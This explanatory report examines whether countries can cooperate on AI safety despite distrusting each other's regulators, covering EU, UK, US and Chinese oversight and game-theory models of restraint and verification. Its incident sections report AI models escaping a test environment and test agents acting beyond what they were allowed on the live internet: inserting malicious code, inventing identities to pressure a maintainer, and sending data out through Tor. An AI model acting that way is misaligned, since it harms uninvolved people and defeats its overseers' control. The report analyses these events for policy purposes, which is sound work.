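# Can countries cooperate on AI safety when they do not trust each other's regulators?

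## Why would one country need to rely on another country's AI regulator?

Governments cooperate on AI safety to limit the harm that advanced AI systems could do. They do this mostly through national authorities, which test AI models or enforce rules on companies within one country. Few countries have a company at the leading edge of AI. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) identifies the United States and China as the countries building the world's most advanced systems. Other governments can do little about these systems without some help from American or Chinese authorities, and the United States and China can do little about each other's systems without similar help.

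Strictly speaking, a regulator is a public body that sets, checks or enforces rules. People also use the word loosely for government institutes that test AI models, although most of these institutes cannot force anyone to do anything.

### How the danger crosses borders

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so lawmakers have needed adjustable rules. The EU's AI Act of 2024 singles out models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may change that threshold, and may also include models below it because of their tested capabilities or number of users.

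Failures of these models can reach another country over the internet within minutes. In July 2026 the American developer OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, a rapporteur for the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Misuse can cross borders just as easily. Someone in a third country can use a model for hacking, and a pathogen designed with a model's help would spread across borders.

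Copying also spreads AI abilities across borders, but more slowly. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run them. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, compared such open-weight models with closed ones on hacking tasks. Two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Based on those figures, a hacking ability that one country's regulator sees in a closed product may be freely available everywhere about half a year later.

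A government worried about a foreign AI developer has few ways to investigate on its own. Its officials have no authority on another state's territory. They can buy access like any customer, but they would see only the finished product with its safeguards on, not the earlier versions, the internal test results or the record of what went wrong in training. The developer's home government may also regard the model weights as a security asset and object to foreigners handling them.

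Open-weight models are an exception because a country can test them without permission from the developer's government. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has assessed the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But such tests usually happen after the weights are published, when nobody can recall the copies.

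A government with a big market can also avoid relying on a foreign regulator by threatening to block companies from that market. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU's powers reach any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. The same threat from Kenya or New Zealand would probably be much less effective. Even the EU has less power over a developer that keeps a model for its own use or never offers it in Europe. In practice, then, most governments have to rely on the regulator in the developer's home country to learn most of what happens inside a laboratory before a model is released.

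### Who oversees advanced AI at the end of 2026

| Body | Can it compel a developer? | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | The European Commission, of which it is a part |
| UK AISI | No | The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| CAISI (US) | No | The Department of Commerce, through NIST |
| National Security Agency (US), under a 2026 order | No | The Department of Defense and the president |
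| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes | The Chinese government and the Communist Party leadership |

The enforcement powers of the European Union's AI Office began on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how they escalate. The Office can first demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't settle the matter, or if the Office is investigating an EU-wide risk, it can evaluate the model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can then require the company to comply with the law, reduce a risk or, at the extreme, withdraw the model. The Commission can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that refuses access also risks a fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

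The extent of that access became clear only in July, with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission may ask for source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to everything the company's own employees can access. It may require the company to switch off logging that would let the company monitor the evaluators. In urgent cases, it may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a "prima facie finding" that the provider broke the law. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address risks from cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, which make up a good part of what worries other governments too.

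The EU's AI Office began with written requests for information, sending developers the first formal ones on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Christoph cites a recommendation by the group Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

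**United Kingdom.** UK AISI has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and developers give it priority access to their top models, but it has no legal power over those developers. Wählisch (2026) observes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the institute can find a dangerous capability and still be unable to make the company strengthen its safeguards or delay the release.

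**United States.** CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older short name is still more familiar. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses adversaries' models and represents the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", so a foreign government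 that uses CAISI's findings is relying on a testing laboratory that also has a mandate to advocate for US interests.

A second American channel, based on the White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly secret. Security agencies measure models' hacking ability against a classified standard, and participating developers give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the order expressly excludes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

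Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president presents this approach as a strength, preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. In early October, Trump announced another body, a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A foreign official looking for "the American regulator" would not easily know which body to contact.

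Registration and testing are mandatory in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, registers generative AI services offered to the public, and a national standards committee, TC260, writes technical requirements for them. The Administration is also the office of a Communist Party commission, which places it very near the top of the political system. Sheehan calls China's AI rules the most extensive and detailed in the world. However, they grew out of a concern with controlling information online, and only later covered the labelling of AI-generated content, companion chatbots and AI agents. Research on frontier safety is also a newer field in China than in the United States. A Chinese registration is therefore good evidence that a company submitted to the state, but much weaker evidence that anyone tested whether its model could, for example, help design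 pathogens.

### Rigour and independence

A country considering whether to rely on one of these bodies has to judge its rigour, meaning whether it has the skill, access, staff and methods to find what is wrong. Legal powers help with access but don't supply skill, staff or methods. The EU has excellent legal rights of access but few people to use them. Britain has enough staff but depends on others to grant it access.

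A well-staffed institute's methods can fail too. In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it. Wählisch recounts that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not actively monitored them. The episode counts against the institute's procedures, but its own staff noticed the behaviour and it published the incident. That is some evidence of openness, the other quality a foreign government needs to judge.

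A regulator is independent if it can report and act on what it finds without being overruled by the firms it oversees or by its own government. Firms and governments exert different kinds of pressure, and a regulator may be well protected against one but exposed to the other.

Pressure from industry is strongest where access is voluntary. A testing institute that criticises a developer too forcefully may lose access to that developer's next model. Wählisch adds that companies can advertise that a government tested their models without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the company's response adequate. The EU has tried to guard against industry pressure by requiring the Commission, when it chooses outside experts, to consider any ownership, staff or resources they share with developers, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

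None of that protects anyone from the Commission. The AI Office is legally just a name for one of the Commission's functions, as the definition attached to *Article 92* shows, and the Commission also conducts the EU's trade policy. CAISI is more plainly exposed to its government. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, remade the institute in 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce quoted him as promising that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to fit the department's directives, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). China's regulator has little to fear from companies, but it has no standing separate from the state.

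The classified American process raises a related worry, because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this concentration of authority and proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from the developers, act as assessors. This would make the assessments more rigorous and more independent of industry, but it would do less to reassure a foreign government, since the assessors would work for the Defense Department.

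Industry pressure mostly makes a regulator more lenient, so other countries can still believe a captured regulator when it reports a bad result. A government can press its regulator to stay quiet about a national champion or to raise alarm about a rival's product, so its influence is harder to correct for.

### A ladder of cooperation

Reliance means using another country's checks in place of one's own, and it comes in degrees. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a UN University report paid for by the Chinese AI company SenseTime, lists harmonisation, standardisation, mutual reciprocity and cooperation as the main legal mechanisms for joining up national systems. These usual terms describe the legal form of cooperation but don't show how badly a country would be hurt if its partner's regulator turned out to be incompetent or dishonest. Ranked by that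 potential harm, the forms of cooperation fall into five levels.

1. **Exchanging information.** Regulators tell one another about threats, rules and ways of testing. The recipient can try a method out and drop it if it is no good, so this step needs almost no reliance. It does carry a risk for the giver. Sheehan warns of a fine line, in some areas, between working out how to test for a dangerous capability and working out how to build it.

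2. **Warning of incidents.** A false alarm usually costs little. Silence is the difficulty, because it may mean that nothing happened, that the regulator failed to notice, or that someone told it to keep quiet. A country that takes silence as good news is already relying on the other side's rigour and independence.

3. **Testing together.** Two regulators examine the same model and both see the raw results, so a weak partner soon shows. The American and British institutes did this before the release of a model while both still had "Safety" in their names, and NIST lists a more recent joint exercise as well. Each still depends on the developer to supply the model it actually means to use, and on the other not to leak.

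4. **Accepting another's results.** One regulator skips its own test because the other has done it. A flaw that the first tester misses, or hides, now passes into both countries unexamined. Rigour and both kinds of independence matter in full here.

5. **Binding mutual limits.** Each country restrains its own developers on condition that the others restrain theirs, for instance by holding back models above some level of capability. If one regulator looks away, the countries that kept their word have slowed down for nothing and may have lost ground to a rival.

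The steps are ordered by how much they require one country to rely on another's regulator, which may not match how difficult they are politically. Rivals might accept a limit they can check for themselves while refusing to show each other a single test. Only the last step requires a regulator that can enforce the limit at home. The EU and China have regulators with such powers. Britain and the United States would need new law, or some other means of control over their developers, before either could promise a binding limit through the bodies that now test their models.

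## What do governments doubt about one another's AI oversight?

Governments seldom publish an opinion of another country's AI regulator. Their doubts show instead when one government withholds a model from an ally's testers, another warns the public about a foreign product, or state-linked media set conditions for talks. Independent researchers supply many of the facts behind these doubts.

Four kinds of doubt are on record in 2026. A government may doubt that another country's testers are competent, that they are independent of the AI industry, or that they are independent of their own government. It may also doubt the other government's good faith, suspecting that officials there talk about safety to hold back a rival. More staff and wider powers can ease doubts about competence, but they worsen doubts about good faith, because a skilled inspector with bad intentions can do more damage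 than an unskilled one.

### Competence

Doubts about Chinese oversight often start from how little Chinese developers publish. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that only five of ten leading Chinese developers released safety results with any model over the previous year. The figure comes from Concordia AI, a research group that announced its 2026 report on the subject in the July issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

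A count by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looks far worse. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that a reader could match to the specific model, and nine of those had one by launch.

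The two counts do not conflict. Concordia AI credits a company if it reports results with at least one release in a year, while SemiAnalysis counts every release, including models older than ChatGPT. Neither count covers American companies, so they can't show that Chinese companies are worse. Both also count only published results. Some companies may have tested privately or shown their results to officials, but a foreign government can't rely on tests it never hears about.

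The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades companies from several countries by one standard. Three companies got failing grades: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. Mistral came last, although the EU is a leader in AI safety regulation. A company's bad grade is therefore poor evidence that its regulator is weak, and this applies to DeepSeek and China as much as to Mistral and the EU.

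The work of China's state-affiliated testers is more direct evidence. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has found high risks in Chinese models but withheld the models' names from most of the results it reported. From most of these results, a foreign official can learn that China has people who know how to test for dangers, but not which models pose them.

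An older complaint that Chinese officials care about little besides political content is becoming outdated. Thorbecke cites Concordia AI's finding that concern in China has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of using it in biology.

GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reports, citing people familiar with the meeting, that White House officials told leading AI companies the government planned to review only closed models for security risks. Under that plan, foreign governments would have no American security review to rely on for American open-weight models.

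### A tester's own failure

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a strong reputation for skill, so the accident in its hacking tests in July 2026 matters to every country that uses its findings. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, gives the fullest account. Staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent targeted real people or organisations on the live internet. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in all, of which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

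One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and sent strangers messages, some of which carried harmful code. Another left public instructions that later agents found and used. This went on from 25 to 28 July, when the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. They found no resulting harm, partly because a human maintainer had refused the malicious code.

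The institute gave several causes. Errors in some prompts made the challenge appear unsolvable by the intended route. The institute had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to reconsider as models improved. This last admission is the most worrying for a foreign government, because the institute's main job is to keep up with what models can do.

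Its remedies follow from the causes:

- Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and are building finer network controls for the hacking tests.
- New monitoring will follow runs as they happen and be able to block an agent's actions.
- Extra checks will confirm that an agent can solve each task in the intended way.
- The institute is searching past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

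It also planned a review by METR, an independent evaluator, though in August the two were still settling the review's scope. On 1 October the AI Security Institute published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether such incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' models. That is unlikely, because the institute disclosed so much embarrassing detail about its own mistakes. Still, the disclosure is weaker evidence of candour than reporting a failure that nobody else could have discovered, because the story might well have come out anyway. The agents had left traces on GitHub, a public platform for sharing code, and the institute had to contact GitHub and the people affected.

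Even so, a government would be wrong to trust UK AISI less after this accident than an institute that has reported none. UK AISI described its test settings as common practice in the field. If that is right, the accident is a reason to worry about every tester that used similar settings, and those that have reported nothing may not have looked. Penalizing UK AISI for its disclosure would also discourage other institutes from reporting their own accidents.

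How much less a partner government should trust UK AISI after the incident depends on what it wants from the institute. The incident makes the institute's warnings more believable, because it has shown that it will report bad news about itself. But it also makes the institute a less attractive place to send a dangerous model with the safeguards off, at least until an outsider has checked the new controls.

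### Independence from industry

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. Other governments may wonder whether a mild British report means that a model is safe or that the institute wants access to the developer's next one. The July incident offers some reassurance, because the institute named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and counted each one's offences even though it depended on both companies for access.

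Beijing's published complaint about American oversight is mainly that Washington lets its companies do as they like. On 30 August 2026, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV and often read for signs of official thinking, set out terms for AI talks with the United States. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the main condition is that before any "substantive" discussion, Washington must prove that its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, presumably those it wants for Chinese companies. Yuyuantantian also said that the US government should guard the security boundaries around AI but had "repeatedly retreated" from doing so.

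The factual part of this complaint was largely right, since American testing was voluntary. The US has since moved a little by requiring developers to report security incidents involving their models, but this is still far short of an audit. Trump's new AI task force announced the requirement on 9 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

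The demand for equal disclosure is awkward for China, though. Chinese law requires companies to register and test their services, but an American official could fairly answer that the public sees very few of the results. If "the same rules" required publishing a safety result with each new model, most of the releases SemiAnalysis counted would have broken them.

Chinese developers have begun to use outside testers, which raises the question of who pays them. DeepSeek commissioned an assessment of one of its models, and Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, sets out the terms. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Those terms deal with the obvious conflict of interest, but they can't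 stop Concordia AI from hoping for a second commission, much as UK AISI wants access to the next model.

### Independence from government

A revealing case of government interference in 2026 involved two close allies, the US and the UK. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report the next day.

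A senior US official gave two reasons. The government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also said the United States had priority "because they're American companies and this has been our policy". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute. It had said that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

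The request extended a policy that had been growing for months. The administration had earlier placed an export control order on Anthropic, which led the company to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. It then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* links both steps to the models' advanced capabilities, which in Anthropic's case had raised fears about hacking. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the White House called its role in choosing who gets such models voluntary, but people familiar with the arrangement disagreed. UK AISI could still test Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so the earlier measures had not ended its access.

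On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give the institute early access. A Reuters summary in the Straits Times gave no reason for the reversal, and neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had responded to questions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so the institute was probably without that model for longer.

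In explaining the hold, the official did not criticise British testing or mention the July accident, and spoke only of securing American systems first and of the companies' nationality. Better work by UK AISI therefore could not have prevented the hold, although allies tend to assume that a good enough testing institute will be given access. UK AISI had years of experience and good relations with the developers, but it lost its access because of a decision by a government to which it does not answer.

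Delay also does particular harm to this kind of testing, because testers who get a model after its release can no longer ask the developer to fix weaknesses before the public has it. Washington loses too, since a British team might catch what American agencies miss. The American preference for going first makes sense if the main fear is that a model could expose weaknesses in government systems. But that fear does not explain why the British couldn't test at the same time under strict security, unless Washington also feared a leak.

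A British law that compelled access would end the institute's dependence on goodwill. It might not help if Washington objected, since an American company could then face a British order to hand over a model and an American order to keep it in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain could act as an honest broker because its institute belongs to neither AI superpower. But the institute depends on the United States for access to the best American models, as Chinese officials will know.

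Doubts about the independence of Chinese testers stem from who runs them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists the leaders of the country's new working group on AI safety standards. The vice-chairs come from bodies including the national cyber emergency centre, CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Lab and has called for exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results. A foreign government might welcome that proposal and still wonder whether the working group could publish a finding that the Chinese Communist Party disliked.

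The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of what the state means by AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Two countries could both certify a model as "safe" and mean different things, even if each tested it competently and honestly. This matters more for anything involving speech or surveillance than for risks that both define in the same way, such as help with making a pathogen.

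### Good faith

On 8 July 2026, China's National Vulnerability Database, a cybersecurity platform run by the industry ministry, warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It alleged that a built-in monitoring mechanism could send users' location and identifying details to remote servers without their consent, according to China Economic Review's *China issues security alert over Claude Code* (2026). The database advised people to remove the tool or install a newer version without the mechanism. Alibaba had already told its staff to stop using Claude Code.

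Much of the warning was specific enough to check. ChinaTechNews' *China Warns Users of 'Security Backdoor Vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) reports that it covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, and that engineers at Alibaba found that Claude Code looked for Chinese time zones and certain network features. Anthropic denied that the tool contained malicious spyware but acknowledged some of the functions. Hale's *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company defended them as a security necessity.

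Anthropic had an obvious motive for looking for Chinese users, because it bars Chinese-controlled companies from its services and has accused Alibaba of gaining access through thousands of fraudulent accounts. That could explain the checks without any plan to spy for Washington, although it doesn't show whether users had agreed to them. The word "backdoor" also suggests a hidden way into someone's computer, while the warning described information being sent out. The evidence concerns one company's conduct, and is relevant to American oversight only as an example of something a regulator might have been expected to catch.

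In August, Yuyuantantian cited covert monitoring by Claude as a sign that American AI had gone wrong. By then the complaint had become part of a larger argument that Washington wants to contain China by turning its own safety boundaries into rules for the whole world. Xi Jinping had made a milder version of this point in July, when he opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

American behaviour gives this suspicion some support. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the US treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies after the Chinese developer Moonshot released a strong open-weight model. At the time, people in Washington were arguing over whether Chinese firms had copied abilities from American models. US officials have also considered extra security reviews for Chinese models, some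 of which CAISI has already tested. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether a model found to be dangerous would be repaired or banned.

Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticises Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while adding restrictions. Xiao also criticises Beijing for calling for technical talks when it had not published an agenda for the official dialogue that the two presidents agreed to start in May. Americans who doubt China's good faith can point to the missing agenda, though Chinese officials may simply not have agreed among themselves yet.

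### Which doubts rest on evidence?

A fair way to sort these complaints is to ask whether someone outside the complaining government can check each one, and whether that government would pass the test it sets for the other.

| Doubt | Can an outsider check it? | Would the doubter's own side pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers publish too few safety results | Yes, from what they release | Unevenly: Anthropic got the top grade in one index, while xAI failed |
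| American developers face no binding audit | Yes, from US government orders | Chinese firms face binding rules, but the public sees few results |
| UK AISI can't contain the agents it tests | Partly, from its own report | Doubtful for any tester that used the same common settings |
| The other side's testers can't defy their government | Partly, from whom they answer to | No, for both China and the United States |
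| The other side uses safety to gain an advantage | Hardly, since it concerns motives | Both sides have given grounds for suspicion |

The first four doubts rest on evidence, and a government can hold them without hostility. It could also say what would remove them, such as specific test results or a completed METR review. Some evidence also supports the doubt about motives, but no test result could settle it, so a government can easily raise it whenever talks become inconvenient.

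A government's complaint about another's oversight can be true and still be a bargaining position. China is right that American rules are weak, but as a condition for starting talks, this complaint would require Washington to concede the main issue in advance, and China has not offered matching disclosure. The US hold on British testing is also a bargaining position. The security concern may have been sincere, but the official offered no public evidence that sharing with UK AISI was dangerous, and "American companies" is a claim about who goes first. If Beijing had kept a Chinese model from foreign testers for the same reason, Washington would probably have called it obstruction.

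## When does distrust prevent cooperation, and when does it not?

Distrust does not always rule out a deal. A country may restrain its AI developers even if it suspects that its rival won't, as long as it would gain enough from joint restraint and lose little enough if the rival cheated. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a way to work out how much distrust would prevent a deal.

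### Two games that look alike

Suppose two countries must each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. If both choose restraint, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2, because they keep pace but run a greater risk of disaster. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets 3 and the other gets 0. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Neither country wants to cheat if the other holds back, since 4 is better than 3, but each fears holding back alone. Each country's best choice is therefore to do what the other does, and they can settle into either joint restraint or a race.

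Raising the payoff for racing against a restrained rival from 3 to 5 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Each country now does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 instead of the 4 each would get if both held back. More trust would not help, because a country certain of its rival's restraint would still race to get 5 rather than 4.

Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, measuring a country's security by its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. That formula has no term for an accident that harms both countries, so pausing alone always makes a country less secure. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by contrast, argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is so dangerous that both sides would prefer joint restraint if they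 could count on it.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show how both views could be right under different conditions. In their model, the game depends mainly on how bad governments think it would be to lose control of a superintelligent system. If they think it would be bad enough, each pauses even if the other races. If they worry little, both race, especially when neither has a clear lead. Between these extremes, the game is either the assurance game or one in which the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake.

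Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The paper's model uses an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, but the paper's main point doesn't depend on that figure. Governments act on the danger they perceive, so Washington and Beijing could look at the same technology and have different preferences about racing.

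### Trust as a belief about preferences

A government can't directly see whether its rival would rather join in restraint or exploit it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built an account of trust on this uncertainty. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains trust in Kydd's account as the probability a country assigns to the other side being benign, meaning that the other side prefers to reciprocate cooperation. In one example, a hostile rival gains more from cheating than a benign one does, with a payoff of 5 rather than 3.

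Suppose a benign country believes there is a probability *p* that its rival actually restrains its developers. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least 2/3.

Doubt about a rival's regulator can lead a government to race even when it mostly trusts the rival's intentions. Suppose a government thinks there is a 90% chance that its rival sincerely means to restrain its companies, and a 70% chance that a sincere rival's regulator can keep those companies in line. Multiplying the two gives a 63% chance of actual restraint, just below the required 67%. Restraint is now worth 2.52 on average and racing 2.63, so the government races. If the rival reasons the same way, it races too, and two mostly friendly states each get 2 instead of 4.

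In this example, doubt about the rival's regulator lowers the chance of restraint more than doubt about the rival's sincerity. A perfect regulator would raise that chance to 90%, while certainty about the rival's sincerity would raise it only to 70%. Even improving the regulator's reliability from 70% to 75% would be enough, because 90% of 75% is 67.5%.

The doubts governments voice about one another's oversight affect different parts of this calculation. Incompetent testers and pressure from industry lower the 70%. Suspicion that a government talks about safety to hold back its rival, or that it would overrule its own regulator, lowers the 90%. Kydd's definition of trust covers only the rival's preferences, so two governments could trust each other completely in that sense and still have good reason to worry about each other's inspectors.

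### Can a country prove that it means well?

A promise to cooperate is weak evidence of good intentions, because a hostile government can make one too. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that countries can reassure each other with costly signals, which are actions that a trustworthy country is more willing to risk than an untrustworthy one. The first step must be big enough that a hostile country will not take it just to exploit its partner later, but small enough that a benign country is not afraid to go first.

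Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played a two-round game for small sums of money. The researchers varied the first-round stakes, made some players benign and others hostile, and told each player only the odds that their partner was benign. As the theory predicts, pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate.

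But the players cooperated much less often than the theory predicts. When they began with only a one-in-three chance that their partner was benign, pairs in which both players were benign failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at middling stakes. Foreign ministers may behave differently, since they have advisers and far more to lose than undergraduates playing for a dollar. Still, the researchers deliberately chose conditions that favored the theory, so the low rate of cooperation is a reason not to expect one well-chosen gesture to overcome deep suspicion.

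Distrust may prevent cooperation partly because people discount good news about an opponent. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that leaders misread each other's motives and dismiss cooperative proposals, and that some promote distrust of a foreign enemy to strengthen their position at home. It recommends a series of small agreements that let each side test the other's good faith at limited risk.

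None of this strengthens a weak regulator. A government could sincerely accept a burdensome limit on its developers and still fail to notice when one of them broke it.

### What verification changes

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a country keeps its commitment, without taking its word for it. Suppose verification catches 80% of cheating, including cheating by companies that a sincere government failed to control. If the cheating is caught early, the other country can resume racing in time to get a payoff of 2, the same as if it had never held back. If not until late, the other country has fallen behind and gets only 1.

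Without detection, restraint against a rival that cheats has a payoff of 0. Early detection raises that payoff to 80% of 2, or 1.6. The condition for restraint becomes 4*p* + 1.6(1 − *p*) ≥ 2 + *p*, which gives *p* ≥ 2/7. With late detection, the payoff is 0.8 and the condition becomes *p* ≥ 6/11.

| Verification | Chance of the rival's restraint needed | Is 63% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3, or 67% | No |
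| Catches 80% of cheating, late | 6/11, or 55% | Yes |
| Catches 80% of cheating, early | 2/7, or 29% | Yes |
| Catches all cheating, early | 0 | Yes |

Two countries that are already close to trusting each other can cooperate even with poor verification. At 63% trust, catching 15% of cheating early would be enough. This supports the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* that verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation, as long as the countries are in an assurance game.

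In a prisoner's dilemma, verification has to deter the rival from cheating. A country that races against a restrained rival gets 5 if nobody notices, but only 2 if early detection sets off a race. With an 80% chance of being caught, cheating is worth 2.6 on average, less than the 4 the country would get by keeping the deal. Verification therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Late detection may not do this, because the cheating country keeps some of its lead. If it still gets more than 3.75 when caught, then at the same 80% chance of detection, cheating is better on average than keeping the deal.

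As a pause in AI development goes on, inspectors can become too slow to catch a violation early, even if they work just as well as before. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly restarts development can advance. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years, it would need less than six.

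As the time to respond shrinks, deterring a secret restart takes more monitoring, until monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the pause. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes the deal unworkable from the start. These figures depend on invented payoffs and an assumed rate of computing growth, so they are not forecasts. But an agreement that lets both sides keep adding chips will probably need faster inspection over time.

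*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if countries could check compliance almost in real time, a country that broke an agreement would have perhaps a few hours to achieve something decisive before it was detected.

### What the example leaves out

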